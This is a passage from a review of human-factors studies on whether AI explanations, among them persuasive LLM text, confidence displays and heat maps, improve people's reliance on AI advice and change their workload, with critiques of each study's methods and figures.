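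### Explanations written to persuade

A language model can write a convincing argument for almost any verdict. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arguments help people judge the verdict. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a model's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

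The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the model's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than without one. Exploratory analysis suggested that explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones, so the extra agreement did not improve people's decisions. Participants learned the right answer after each case, but this may have helped little.

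People responded most slowly after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, and their times varied widely. The researchers had asked the model to write these explanations in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. Some of the delay may therefore come from people trying to make sense of odd arguments or resist them, and ordinary explanations might not cause that part of the delay.

The response times leave out much of the time spent reading, because the text appeared word by word and timing started only when it was complete. At the average delay between words, one neutral explanation of nearly 190 words would have taken about 12 seconds to appear. Reading it all at four words a second would take about 47 seconds. Most participants finished 26 cases and several questionnaires within 20 minutes, or 46 seconds per case at most, so many of them probably skimmed.

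Skimming the explanations would have been sensible because they mostly repeated facts already in the table, such as the student's absences and study time, and so replaced little searching. They mainly added an argument for the model's prediction. People may have found the task easier because they had an argument to follow, but Marusich and colleagues did not measure workload.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), explanations in words also led doctors and medical students to rely too much on an AI. The 85 participants each analysed 80 chest X-rays with the AI's help, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Both the AI's answer and its explanation could be wrong, so a careful reader had to check both.

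### Mental demand and stress among clinicians

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) examines how workload changes as explanations become more detailed. In the study, 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, decided whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They judged ten images without help, then four sets of ten with an AI that was 81 per cent accurate overall.

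In the first of these sets, the AI gave only its diagnosis. In the second it added its probabilities, in the third it also marked suspected tumours, and in the fourth it distinguished areas of high and low confidence within those marks. After each set, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales from the NASA-TLX. The table shows how each rating changed from the first set.

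| Added to the diagnosis | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Probabilities, location and areas of confidence | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the rise of 0.39 in stress was significant (p = 0.015). Rezaeian and colleagues write in their discussion that the most detailed display increased mental demand, but in their own figures mental demand was slightly lower with that display than with the diagnosis alone. They suggest that the marked location caused stress because it took effort to interpret. That does not easily explain why stress was lower again in the last set, which contained the same information and more.

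Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice could have hidden a rise in mental demand, and tiredness could have added to the stress. The experiment gives no good evidence that detailed explanations made the work more mentally demanding, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

Diagnoses took about 50 per cent longer when the AI was less than 90 per cent confident than when the display gave no confidence figure. The clinicians may have been more careful with doubtful advice, but the images were probably also harder to diagnose. The clinicians also agreed with doubtful advice less often, and when they disagreed with it they had to enter their own diagnosis, which took extra time.

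The paper also concludes that high confidence made clinicians less accurate, probably through over-reliance. Its table shows a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low confidence. The estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise for every other outcome, so the larger drop should be the significant one. Either the two drops or their p-values seem to be swapped, so it is unclear whether high or low confidence made clinicians less accurate.

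### When the decision itself is hard

Explanations would help checkers most on items they find hard to judge. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues tested this with 34 people in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (2024), estimating each person's workload from electrical activity in the brain. Participants had six seconds to choose which of four options matched the object in a noisy picture. They then saw an AI's answer, which was right 80 per cent of the time, and chose again. In half the experiment, a Grad-CAM heat map accompanied the AI's answer.

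The researchers sorted each person's decisions into high and low workload using brain signals recorded during the first choice, before the AI's answer appeared. When workload was low, people using the AI were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone. When it was high, they were less accurate than the AI alone, and their odds of resisting a wrong answer were about a tenth as high.

The way Zhang and colleagues counted over-reliance exaggerates this difference. When someone's first answer was wrong, they counted a switch to a different wrong answer from the AI as over-reliance, but left the case out if she kept her own answer. Hard pictures lead to more wrong first answers, and so to more cases that could raise measured over-reliance but not lower it.

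The experiment also can't separate the effects of workload from those of knowledge. A hard picture takes more effort to examine and gives people less reason to prefer their own answer, so they might follow the AI even if they felt no strain. A checker who is tired after hundreds of easy labels has a high workload for a different reason and may respond differently.

Heat maps had no significant effect on over-reliance or accuracy at either workload level. On high-workload decisions, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.14 times as high with a heat map (95 per cent confidence interval 0.97 to 1.36), so a modest benefit remains possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heat map often marks a sensible area even when the AI is wrong, so it is a poor tool for detecting errors. They avoided text because reading would have disturbed the brain recordings, and a written explanation might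 have had a different effect. Because the time was fixed at six seconds, explanations could not make people faster or slower.

### Replacing work or adding to it

Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from differences in how much of the checker's work they replace. A source passage can shorten her search by giving her evidence she would otherwise have had to find. In the vehicle missions, displaying the calculation saved people from doing the sums. A persuasive text about facts already on the screen replaces almost none of her work, and a counterfactual answers a question about the AI that she might never have asked.

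A counterfactual may still be worth reading, because it can show a reviewer that an alert depends entirely on one address, which she can then check first. She does have to read it, though, and if the address is right, she may still have to examine the rest of the alert. She is more likely to save work if she can open the explanation only when she has doubts, as people could with the hybrid display.

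Most of these experiments can't show whether explanations become more or less useful as reliability falls. Irons and colleagues kept reliability at 70 per cent for everyone, Zhang and colleagues kept it at 80 per cent, and Rezaeian and colleagues used a single model throughout. Marusich and colleagues used a model that was somewhat more accurate about incomes than about students, but the two tasks differed in many other ways.

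In their experiment with general practitioners, Chu and colleagues varied the AI's reliability but compared explanation formats only with each other. How much longer the doctors took with the less reliable AI depended on the format, but the effect of reliability on workload and trust did not differ significantly between formats.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict because lower reliability increases both the checking an explanation could replace and the risk of relying on it. In the running example from Lijo's model, the best checking time is 1.4 seconds when 1 label in 15 is wrong and 9.5 seconds when 1 in 3 is wrong. An explanation that takes 5 seconds to read can't save time in the first case. It could save time in the second if it replaced more than about half the checking, but a third of the explanations would accompany wrong labels.
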